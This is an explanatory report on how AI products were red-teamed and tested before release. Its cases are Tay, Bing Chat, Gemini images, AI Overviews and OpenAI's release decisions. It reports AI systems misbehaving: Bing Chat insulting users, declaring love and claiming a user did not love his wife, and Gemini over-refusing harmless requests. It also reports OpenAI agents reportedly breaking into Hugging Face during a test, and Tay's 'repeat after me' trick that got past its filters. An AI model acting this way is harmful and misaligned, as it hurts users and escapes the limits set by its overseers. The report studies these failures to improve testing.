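The 85% success rate is also generous. It matches the paper's 573 "findings", which include every attack that scored at least 0.3 out of 1. But the paper lists only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, so the other 152 findings must be attacks that it classes elsewhere as refusals. The success rate is 62% without them, and 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so a different judge might have produced a different figure.

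The three hours end with the automatic report, and checking the 573 findings at two minutes each would take a person another 19 hours. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that judge models can inflate scores, and their software lets people correct them. They also expect a full assessment to take days. The agent plausibly saves a great deal of work, since it wrote all the code and made 7,727 separate attempts, but the trial doesn't show how much sooner a team would have results it could trust.

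Agents can also devise attacks. The agent in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) succeeded 78% of the time using only methods it proposed, and 75% using only methods people devised. It did better using both kinds (the paper gives 82% in one place and 86% in another). It also produced a wider range of test cases than PAIR, an earlier automated method.

### Harms that nobody named

Automation lets a team test a known harm in many more ways and repeat the test in other languages or after every update, but it does not ensure that the tests cover every kind of harm. The 68 goals in the Llama Scout trial all concerned harmful content or unfair bias. More attacks on those goals would not have revealed whether a furniture chatbot tells a father to leave a bookcase unsecured.

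The judge can also exclude a harm. OpenAI's moderation filter has no category for misinformation. In the study by Wan and colleagues, it missed 35 successful attacks, 23 of which involved requests for misinformation. Testing it with more fake news would mostly have added to the misses.

A broader goal helps automated testing find harms that nobody named. The shop could tell the attacking model to play customers with young children, and tell the judge to flag any advice that might injure someone. The program might then find the bookcase problem even if nobody had thought of it. But the judge would still have to identify the danger that a bookcase that isn't fixed to the wall can fall on a child who climbs it, and broad instructions leave it more to interpret.

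People can also ask what someone might build with a chatbot. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wondered whether a persuasive model could help a scammer. They connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to make a system that could try to talk a victim into a scam. A program that only sent written prompts to the model would not have tested this combination.

Staff should also read some of the replies that the judge passed, because unrecognised harms are most likely to be there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left these replies out because labelling them would have cost too much, so it doesn't show what its judges missed. A small random sample is affordable. If a competent reader checks 300 passed replies and finds nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% for the share of passed replies in that test that are harmful.

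## How Tay and Bing Chat failed after testing

Microsoft tested both Tay and Bing Chat before launching them. It withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016 and restricted Bing Chat within two weeks of its launch in February 2023. The company set up its AI Red Team between the two launches and tested Bing Chat far more thoroughly than it had tested Tay.

### What Microsoft tested before Tay

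Tay was a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a teenage girl. Microsoft designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to learn from its conversations with them. The company already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology from the week of the launch, Microsoft said it had built "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. The apology gives no details of what the filters blocked, how many people took part in the studies, or what the stress tests involved.

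Microsoft says the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which suggests the testers mostly had friendly users in mind. Microsoft also says it had prepared for many types of abuse, but it may have spent less effort on hostile users.

XiaoIce's record may have given Microsoft false reassurance about Tay. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft's similar bots in China and Japan had never caused anything like the trouble Tay did. But those bots had different users on different social networks, so their good record was little evidence of how Tay would behave on Twitter.

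### Tay's first day

Tay went online on March 23, 2016. Within hours, users had gotten it to deny the Holocaust, praise Hitler and abuse women (Fortune, 2016). In one post, Tay called Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already suffered a great deal of online abuse, a "whore". Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted many of the posts, but screenshots kept circulating.

Microsoft has confirmed only the outline of what went wrong with Tay. It says that some users made a coordinated attack within the first 24 hours and exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't identify in its apology. It also says that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and acknowledges that Tay sent out offensive images as well as words.

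To explain Tay's failure, BuzzFeed News pointed to a "repeat after me" game in which Tay copied whatever a user wrote. In one exchange, a user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such matters, so the user started the game and got the remark that way. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and someone gave it a picture of Hitler.

Unnamed sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. If the account of the game is right, the safeguards worked when Tay composed its own answer but not when it copied a user's words. Testers could have checked the safeguards and the game separately and found nothing wrong with either.

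The game probably doesn't explain everything. Reason pointed out that Tay also learned from its conversations, so it could draw on racist remarks when it replied to other people. Microsoft came closest to confirming this when it wrote that AI systems "feed off" both good and bad interactions. Engineers can switch off a game in minutes, but to fix a bot that learns from strangers, they need some control over what it learns.

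People also disagreed about whether users had coordinated the attack. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that traced the abuse, found that users had started a thread about Tay on launch day on 4chan, a message board site known for trolling. Reason wrote that some users might have worked together but that coordination probably didn't explain much. BuzzFeed News described something in between, in which people noticed that a trick worked and joined in.

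Whichever account is right, anyone on Twitter could see a successful attack on Tay and copy it, which participants in Microsoft's user studies probably could not do. In a private study, a participant who discovers that a bot will repeat anything has no audience, and the researchers may never learn that thousands of others would enjoy exploiting this.

### The precautions Microsoft could have taken

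According to another Fortune (2016) article, technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested some simple precautions. He said Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of Tay's replies, or had people check its posts for the first few days, even if that slowed Tay down.

A list of blocked terms would have stopped some of the insults, but it would have missed Holocaust denial written in ordinary words. Human checking would have worked better, because a moderator could have held back Tay's worst replies before they were posted publicly. It would also have made Tay slower and more expensive, and the delay might have made a chatbot meant for quick banter less fun. Still, a few days of checking would probably have revealed the attack before the public saw most of the replies it produced.

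In its first public response, Microsoft blamed users. It said in a statement quoted by TechRepublic that it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft later apologized and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. It promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious use.

Tay came back online on March 30, a week after the first failure, and posted rapidly until Microsoft made its account private. The company told CNBC that it had inadvertently put the bot online during testing. The test version could evidently still post to the public account. Microsoft needed to separate its tests from the live product, since better attack prompts would not have prevented this.

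Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told TechRepublic that the problem "will continue to happen". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later described Tay as a catalysing event that had forced the company to solve such problems (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). He said this in the month Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

### What Microsoft tested before Bing Chat

Bing Chat was a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine that answered questions with the help of web searches. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In an account that it last updated in February 2024, Microsoft describes several stages of testing:

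- **The model:** From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without extra safeguards. They deliberately tried to produce harmful answers and find ways of misusing the model.
- **The system:** Experts from several disciplines carried out numerous rounds of red teaming on the Bing features before the preview, looking for ways that hostile users could exploit them.
- **Ordinary use:** Other testers, who did not act as attackers, looked for shortcomings in the new features.
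- **Simulated conversations:** Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A program followed the templates in the role of a user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations according to written guidelines.

Microsoft's description of the simulations covers an updated version, so some of that work may have come after the launch. Even without that work, the programme was broad, covering both the model and the system, and both hostile and ordinary users.

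Microsoft doesn't state how long the test conversations were. Its templates also depended on experts predicting which conversations might cause harm. The company measured jailbreaks, harmful content and statements that the chatbot's sources didn't support. A conversation in which a chatbot tells a married man he doesn't love his wife may be disturbing without clearly fitting any of these categories, so it could have passed even if it had come up in testing.

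### What early users encountered

Microsoft released Bing Chat in early February 2023 as a limited preview for people on a waiting list. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, mentioned testers in more than 169 countries.

One user asked where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water* in Blackpool, England. Bing Chat replied that the film wasn't out yet because it would open in December 2022. It correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but claimed that this was before December 2022. It then argued that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Fortune (2023) reported the exchange on February 14.

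Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had a more hostile conversation. The chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, insulted O'Brien's appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien told NPR that he found its replies deeply unsettling, even though he knew it couldn't think or feel.

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him, and claimed that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then declared its love again.

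A sensible question about a rake didn't end the trouble, and Microsoft's description of the product suggests why. For each reply, the system sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's written instructions and the top search results. There was little conversation to send early in a chat, but later the model received pages of emotional dialogue along with the question about the rake, and it probably continued in the same tone.

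Microsoft itself gave two explanations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which could produce a style the company hadn't intended. Microsoft thought this took so much prompting that most people would never see it.

These explanations fit Roose's conversation better than the one about the film, which began with an ordinary request and went wrong with the first answer. They also do not explain the factual mistakes in Microsoft's launch demonstration. Long conversations were therefore only one of the conditions in which the product failed. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected Bing Chat's early failures, was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked the demonstration's examples in advance, and thought that inventing financial figures was close to the worst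 fault a search engine could have.

### What the 71% approval measured

In the same post that described the problem with long chats, Microsoft called the feedback mostly positive and reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up".

An approval rate like this is almost useless for detecting rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 turned hostile and everyone who had one gave it a thumbs down. Overall approval would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a million people each had one conversation, a thousand of them would have had a hostile one.

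The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Microsoft didn't say how many people had rated an answer, or how many of the remaining 29% disliked theirs. Ratings of individual answers could easily miss a conversation that got worse over two hours.

Microsoft said in the post that some people had chatted for two hours and that others were using the product for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". Such reports were better evidence than the percentage because they showed which conditions the company should have been testing.

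### The limits on conversation length

Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns of one question and one answer each, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. It also limited each user to 50 turns a day, according to gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago*. When asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing Chat now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

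The limit ended each session well before the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble, without repairing the model itself. It was a sensible quick fix because it didn't require anyone to know exactly why the model behaved badly, but it also interrupted useful conversations. It was less effective against failures that began with the first answer, like the one about the film.

Microsoft announced a higher limit within days. According to Business Today (2023), engineers took several months to make long conversations possible without unexpected outbursts, and the chatbot still often gave wrong answers.

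Microsoft could have used the same limit from the start. It restricted who could join the preview and required a Microsoft account for full access, but it let people talk to the chatbot for hours. If its testers had mainly examined short conversations, it could have allowed only those at launch and raised the limit as it tested longer ones. The limit would have been easy to build, though reviewers might have found the product less impressive.

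### Was such use really unexpected?

Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, told NPR that the company hadn't expected people to have hours-long conversations that became personal. He described the failures as a handful of examples among the million testers the company had by then. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", an argument companies often make for releasing products early.

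Mehdi's handful of cases includes only those that came to public attention. Journalists publish their strange conversations, but most other users probably just close the window. Without a search of the chat records, published examples give little idea of how often the failure happened.

Scott's claim is too strong. The company could have tested what happened after 15 or 20 questions without predicting that someone would spend two hours discussing love with a search engine, which may be impossible to predict. It could have asked employees to keep talking to the chatbot for an afternoon, or set its simulated user to continue for 50 turns. Both tests could be run in a laboratory, though they might have missed the fault.

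Tay had also given Microsoft reason to expect users to provoke its chatbots. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) found it bewildering that the company hadn't caught the more obvious flaws, because it should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when provoked.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that a competitor overtakes it, and that it is very unclear how much testing is enough. He still thought Microsoft had released Bing Chat irresponsibly, given how many people would use it.

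### The complaints from India

Microsoft had received a warning from a user more than two months before it launched Bing Chat. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on the company's support forum about a chatbot called Sidney. The bot had become rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered, "You cannot report me to anyone," and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed".

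The chatbot also wrote that it did not need or want feedback (quoted in Willison, 2023). Another forum user thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied to Gupta to ask whether the post was about Bing.

In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the critic Gary Marcus pointed to a second complaint, from December 5, which he thought anticipated the argumentative tone and emoticons Bing Chat later used. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* also mentioned trials in Indonesia.

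These complaints are limited evidence. Mollman could not independently confirm that the chatbot had written the replies Gupta posted. Windows Central noted that Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot and threatened it, so the conversation was already hostile. But people swear at chatbots, and the replies closely resembled those that other users received in February.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and that the team had received "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. According to Matsakis, Parakhin later corrected himself and accepted that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some cases.

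Parakhin's first statement may have honestly described the data he had. If his team looked only at ratings inside the product, it would have missed forum posts. Most people who have a bad experience never write to a forum, so even one or two complaints should have led someone to look for more.

### Which model did the trials use?

Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokesperson, said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. If so, both Gupta's complaint and the lack of complaints that Parakhin had cited were weaker evidence about the new product, because a year of trials with an old model can't establish how safe a new one is.

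Others have disputed Microsoft's account of the models. The fullest exchange appeared in a June 2024 New York Times story, which NZ Herald republished. In April 2026, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article about an investigation by The New Yorker, added another claim.

| Date | Who made the claim | Model used in India |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft | Earlier models, in trials that began in late 2020 |
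| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher | An unreleased version of GPT-4 in 2022, as some OpenAI employees believed |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw, Microsoft | Neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model |
| April 2026 | Madhyamam | GPT-4, which Microsoft is said to have confirmed |

Kokotajlo also said he had been told that Microsoft started the 2022 test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that was supposed to review new models for major risks. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop the wider release. Shaw disputed this, saying that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

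Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. Some form of joint review therefore probably existed when the disputed test took place. This may be compatible with Shaw's mention of a predecessor if the board got its name later.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, likewise states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. This supports Kokotajlo's account, although both may rely on the same people at OpenAI. Madhyamam's report of a confirmation would settle which model was tested, but the article doesn't quote Microsoft or name the person who gave the confirmation.

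Roulston and Kokotajlo could both be right. Trials that began in 2020 must have used older models at first, since GPT-4 did not exist yet, and Microsoft could have given some users GPT-4 two years later. Shaw's denial is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. None of these accounts establishes which model replied to Gupta.

If the model in the complaint was GPT-4, a post on Microsoft's own public forum had described the fault in nearly the same model the company was about to release. Even if the model was older, the complaint was a good reason to test the new one the same way. A tester could have compared the new model with a robot, insulted it, threatened to report it and watched what happened.

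### A fault in testing or in handling feedback?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the company's preparations, writing that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study potential harms, build special measurement tools and develop safeguards. He added that much of this work was unprecedented. Matsakis quoted his account alongside her criticism.

Microsoft's later, more detailed description supports Smith's claim that the company did a lot of testing. But Smith listed activities rather than results, and even a large testing programme leaves gaps. Microsoft says it learned "during the preview period" that very long chats could lead to unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. This implies that its earlier tests either hadn't covered such chats adequately or hadn't revealed the fault.

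The failure to test long conversations with Bing Chat properly was more serious than the failure to foresee Tay's attackers. If the press explanation is right, Microsoft would have had to anticipate a particular trick to protect Tay. Conversation length is an obvious thing to test, and Bing Chat's makers had to decide how much of the earlier exchange to send to the model, so they knew that the amount would affect its replies.

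Microsoft also handled feedback badly. Gupta reported the problem in a place Microsoft provided for such reports, but the representative who answered apparently didn't know about the trial. The complaint would have been useful only if support staff had recognised the product and passed the post to its developers, and someone had then reproduced the behaviour and added it to the tests. Parakhin's correction suggests that this process failed early, because his team hadn't included such cases in its analysis.

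Better testing could have revealed the fault to Microsoft before the forum posts did, and better handling of feedback could then have made up for the gap in testing. Both failed. The evidence for the testing failure is stronger because it comes from Microsoft's own account, while the evidence on feedback depends on a few forum posts and one executive's brief correction.

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft was either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Some people may instead have known about the problem and considered it tolerable in a preview. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. If the report is accurate, OpenAI, which made the model, had told at least some of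 the people responsible for Bing Chat about the danger, whether or not anyone had read the forum.

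## How Google's Gemini images and AI Overviews failed

Tay's users set out to corrupt it, and some of Bing Chat's early users deliberately provoked it. Google had two public failures in 2024 that users weren't trying to cause. In February its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers for people who wanted an ordinary historical scene, and in May the AI Overviews in its search engine recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

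### What Google tested before it launched the images

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, at the start of February 2024. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a text-to-image model. Google's launch announcement, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, claims "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" to find harmful and problematic content. It describes guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures, and filters against pictures of named people. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, adds that it checked the training data, the users' prompts and the finished images. The announcement doesn't say how many prompts the testers tried or what they found.

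Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes some of the pictures that spread on social media: Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier. Gemini also often didn't produce pictures of white people when users asked for them, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature by February 22.

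### A correction that went too far

Image models learn from collections of images in which most people are white and, for example, most doctors are men. Without correction, they tend to reproduce or exaggerate those proportions. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tried to prevent this. He pointed out that Gemini had users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the product to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

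Raghavan's other explanation was that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended. It mistook some harmless prompts for sensitive ones and refused them, a fault known as over-refusal. He doesn't say when the model became more cautious. If this happened after the last round of tests, even a good test of refusals could have missed it.

A test for stereotypes, like Microsoft's count of men and women in pictures of bosses, would not have caught the first fault. The table shows how three hypothetical versions of an image model might do on a similar test and on a historical prompt.

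| Version | "A doctor" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nearly all white men (fail) | Historically plausible (pass) |
| Correction applied to every prompt | A range of people (pass) | A range of people (fail) |
| Correction applied only where it fits | A range of people (pass) | Historically plausible (pass) |

A team that tested only prompts like the first could not tell the second version from the third, and might even prefer the second if its stronger correction produced more variety. To find the fault, the team also needed to test prompts for which variety would be wrong.

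Tests for harmful content similarly miss over-refusal. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score because it would never produce a violent or sexual picture. To catch over-refusal, testers have to include harmless prompts and count a refusal as a failure. Two examples in Raghavan's post would be suitable, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". A tester could request the same teacher as Black, white and Asian, 50 times each, and compare the number of refusals. Since Gemini often did not fulfil requests for white people, even this small test would probably have exposed the problem if it existed before the launch.

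Removing the correction would have brought the stereotypes back, and it isn't always obvious when an image should show a range of people. A nurse in Chicago in the 1950s, for example, could plausibly be Black or white.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, wrote in Time that the episode had exposed Google's "inexpert strategy". She says her team had warned about this kind of problem in language models, though she is not a neutral observer.

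### What Google promised and what it changed

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch processes, new product guidelines and "robust evals and red-teaming". Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, told a gathering of developers in March 2024 that the company had messed up, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly.

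Brin's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Google claimed extensive red teaming when it launched the feature, and more attempts to make Gemini produce violent or sexual pictures would not have revealed that it drew popes inaccurately. The testers needed different prompts and a clearer idea of what the product should do.

Google's later changes suggest that it came to a similar view. When Google announced the return of images of people in August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3, its *New in Gemini* listed "improved evaluation sets" and "clear product principles" alongside red-teaming exercises. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors.

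Pichai had hoped to relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. Google warned in the announcement that some pictures would still be imperfect, but it gave no rate for inaccurate pictures or refusals, so readers can't tell whether it fixed both faults or reduced one by worsening the other.

### Why AI Overviews recommended rocks and glue

AI Overviews are summaries that a version of Gemini writes and Google places above its search results, with links to web pages. According to 9to5Google (2024), Google introduced the feature as an experiment a year before opening it to the general public in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of people within a week.

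After users shared a series of absurd answers, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a company blog post, *AI Overviews*, that before the launch Google had red-teamed the feature, evaluated samples of typical queries, and run it on a share of real search traffic. In principle this is a sensible mixture, since it covers hostile users, ordinary questions and live use.

Reid's main example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google this before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discuss it seriously, a gap Reid calls a data void. One satirical article did discuss it, and a geological software company had republished the article on its website. The search system found that page, which matched the question exactly, and the overview repeated its advice. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’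 in Google Search*, Willison (2024) identified the satirical newspaper The Onion and jokes on Reddit as sources of the errors, and called gullibility a fundamental trait of language models.

Google had designed the overviews to show only information that top web results support. That safeguard doesn't help when the supporting page is a joke. A tester who compared the rock answer with its source would have found that they agreed.

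Typical queries were also unlikely to include the question about rocks. But testers could have found this type of fault without thinking of rocks, for example by turning a few hundred headlines from satirical websites into questions.

Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fakes. According to her post, Overviews giving dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared". Google acknowledged the answers about rocks and glue, so those were real, but outsiders mostly have to take its word on which screenshots were fake. Reid suggested that anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot run the search themselves. Getting the same answer is good evidence that the screenshot was real, but getting a normal answer doesn't prove it was fake, because Google's system can answer the same query differently seconds later and the company was changing it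 that week.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical queries to keep them from producing overviews, and limited the use of satire, humour and potentially misleading advice written by users. It also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. These changes mostly restrict when an overview appears and what it draws on, and don't necessarily make the model better at recognising a joke.

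### What "one in 7 million" counts

According to Reid's post, Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, so the figure leaves out most wrong answers, such as an incorrect year for a museum's opening. Reid doesn't say whether the advice to eat rocks counted as a violation. Because the rate is based on unique queries, a bad answer that a million people saw may count only once.

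In the post, Google said only that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page excerpts it displays at the top of the results, and gave no figure for either. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) collected results for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, and people compared the answers by hand. Where both features appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. Google's claim could still be true, because two features can be equally accurate and both be wrong fairly often.

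Oumi, an AI start-up, measured wrong answers directly for the New York Times, whose report the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi entered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions, and found that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer version of Gemini. A 9% error rate is about 630,000 times as high as one in 7 million, which gives some idea of how much the rate depends on what is counted.

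The newspaper extrapolated from the 9% to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, apparently assuming that every one of Google's 5 trillion searches a year produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries. At that rate, there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour, if ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions, which OpenAI deliberately made hard.

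Google told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that Oumi's study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and didn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder noted that the study also didn't show whether ordinary search results would have served users better. These are good reasons to distrust the exact error rate, but weaker reasons to doubt the improvement, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

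The share of correct answers that linked to pages that didn't fully support them got worse over the same period, rising from 37% in October to 56% in February. The title of Oumi's own account calls half of the overviews "untrustworthy", but many of those answers were true and just hard to check from the links. Google prints a warning under each overview telling people to double-check it, but the company can be legally responsible for the errors, as Bonk (2026) reported in June in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

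### Were unusual queries the problem?

Reid's explanation accounts for the answer about rocks, but not for the one Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, received late in 2025 when he asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. In another overview, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him.

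Xu and colleagues' study is useful because it goes beyond single cases and covers popular queries. In March and April 2026 they took searches that were trending in the United States, used a language model to split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and had it compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of all claims, a source contradicted the claim or the sources conflicted with one another, and for the other 7.0% the sources didn't address it. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

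This study measured whether sources supported the claims, so some of the unsupported claims may still be correct. About half the queries concerned sport, and Xu and colleagues didn't check social media pages, which may have supported a few more claims. But human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The result is hard to reconcile with Reid's assurance that the overviews only show what top web results support. Better sources alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a source's credibility had little to do with whether the overview reported it accurately.

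Hu and colleagues took health questions from records of real searches and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the resulting AI Overviews. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Despite the restrictions Google had announced in 2024, 96.4% of the questions produced an overview. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

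That figure applies only to questions with such a warning, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all health overviews are dangerous. A language model did the grading, although on a sample it agreed with doctors slightly better than they agreed with one another. Google could also object that half of the questions were longer than 30 words, which is unusual for a search. But in her own post, Reid had welcomed the longer, more complex questions that overviews were leading people to ask.

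Agnoli and colleagues also found that 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Overviews that did cite sources could still go beyond them. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Unusual queries remain a weakness. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he had beaten other technology journalists. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson said that most examples of this kind were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", much as the company had said about the rocks. In that case a joke happened to fill a data void, while Germain filled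 one on purpose, with a page that a filter for satire might not recognise. But a realistic search, such as one for a small clinic or a local builder, may also turn up only a page or two, written by the business itself.

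## How test results reach the decision to release

When a red team reports a fault, someone at the company has to weigh it against everything else the company knows about the product and decide whether it justifies a delay. Outsiders seldom learn how that decision was made. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed public account of one such decision, about a ChatGPT update that the company launched in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

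### Which tests can stop a release

Some tests are blocking, meaning the company won't release a product that fails them. Others only track whether the product is getting better or worse. The furniture shop might have a blocking test for whether its chatbot refunds sofas without a valid order, and also track how many of its replies are curt. A single wrong refund would then stop the launch, but the manager could weigh a rise in curt replies against other considerations and launch anyway.

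In early 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It tested for made-up facts and deception too, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a release. A new model could therefore be somewhat less honest than the previous one without failing any test that could block its release.

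It is harder to tell from outside who decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the company's leaders decide after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. A board committee oversees the process. These rules don't cover a chatbot's personality, and in its account of the April update, OpenAI writes only that "we" decided.

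By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had added checks well before launch. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a blocking evaluation of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, before using the model internally. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements. Late findings are usually harder to act on than early ones, so these early checks may matter more than another test just before release.

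### What deadlines do to testing

If there is no launch date, a tester who notices something odd can take another week to investigate, but once customers and investors expect the product on a certain day, that extra week means a public delay. The Chinese managers who ordered their testers to halt an attack dealt with this pressure by preventing any further results they would have had to consider.

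The best-known report of shortened testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* specifies six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, and they attributed this to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

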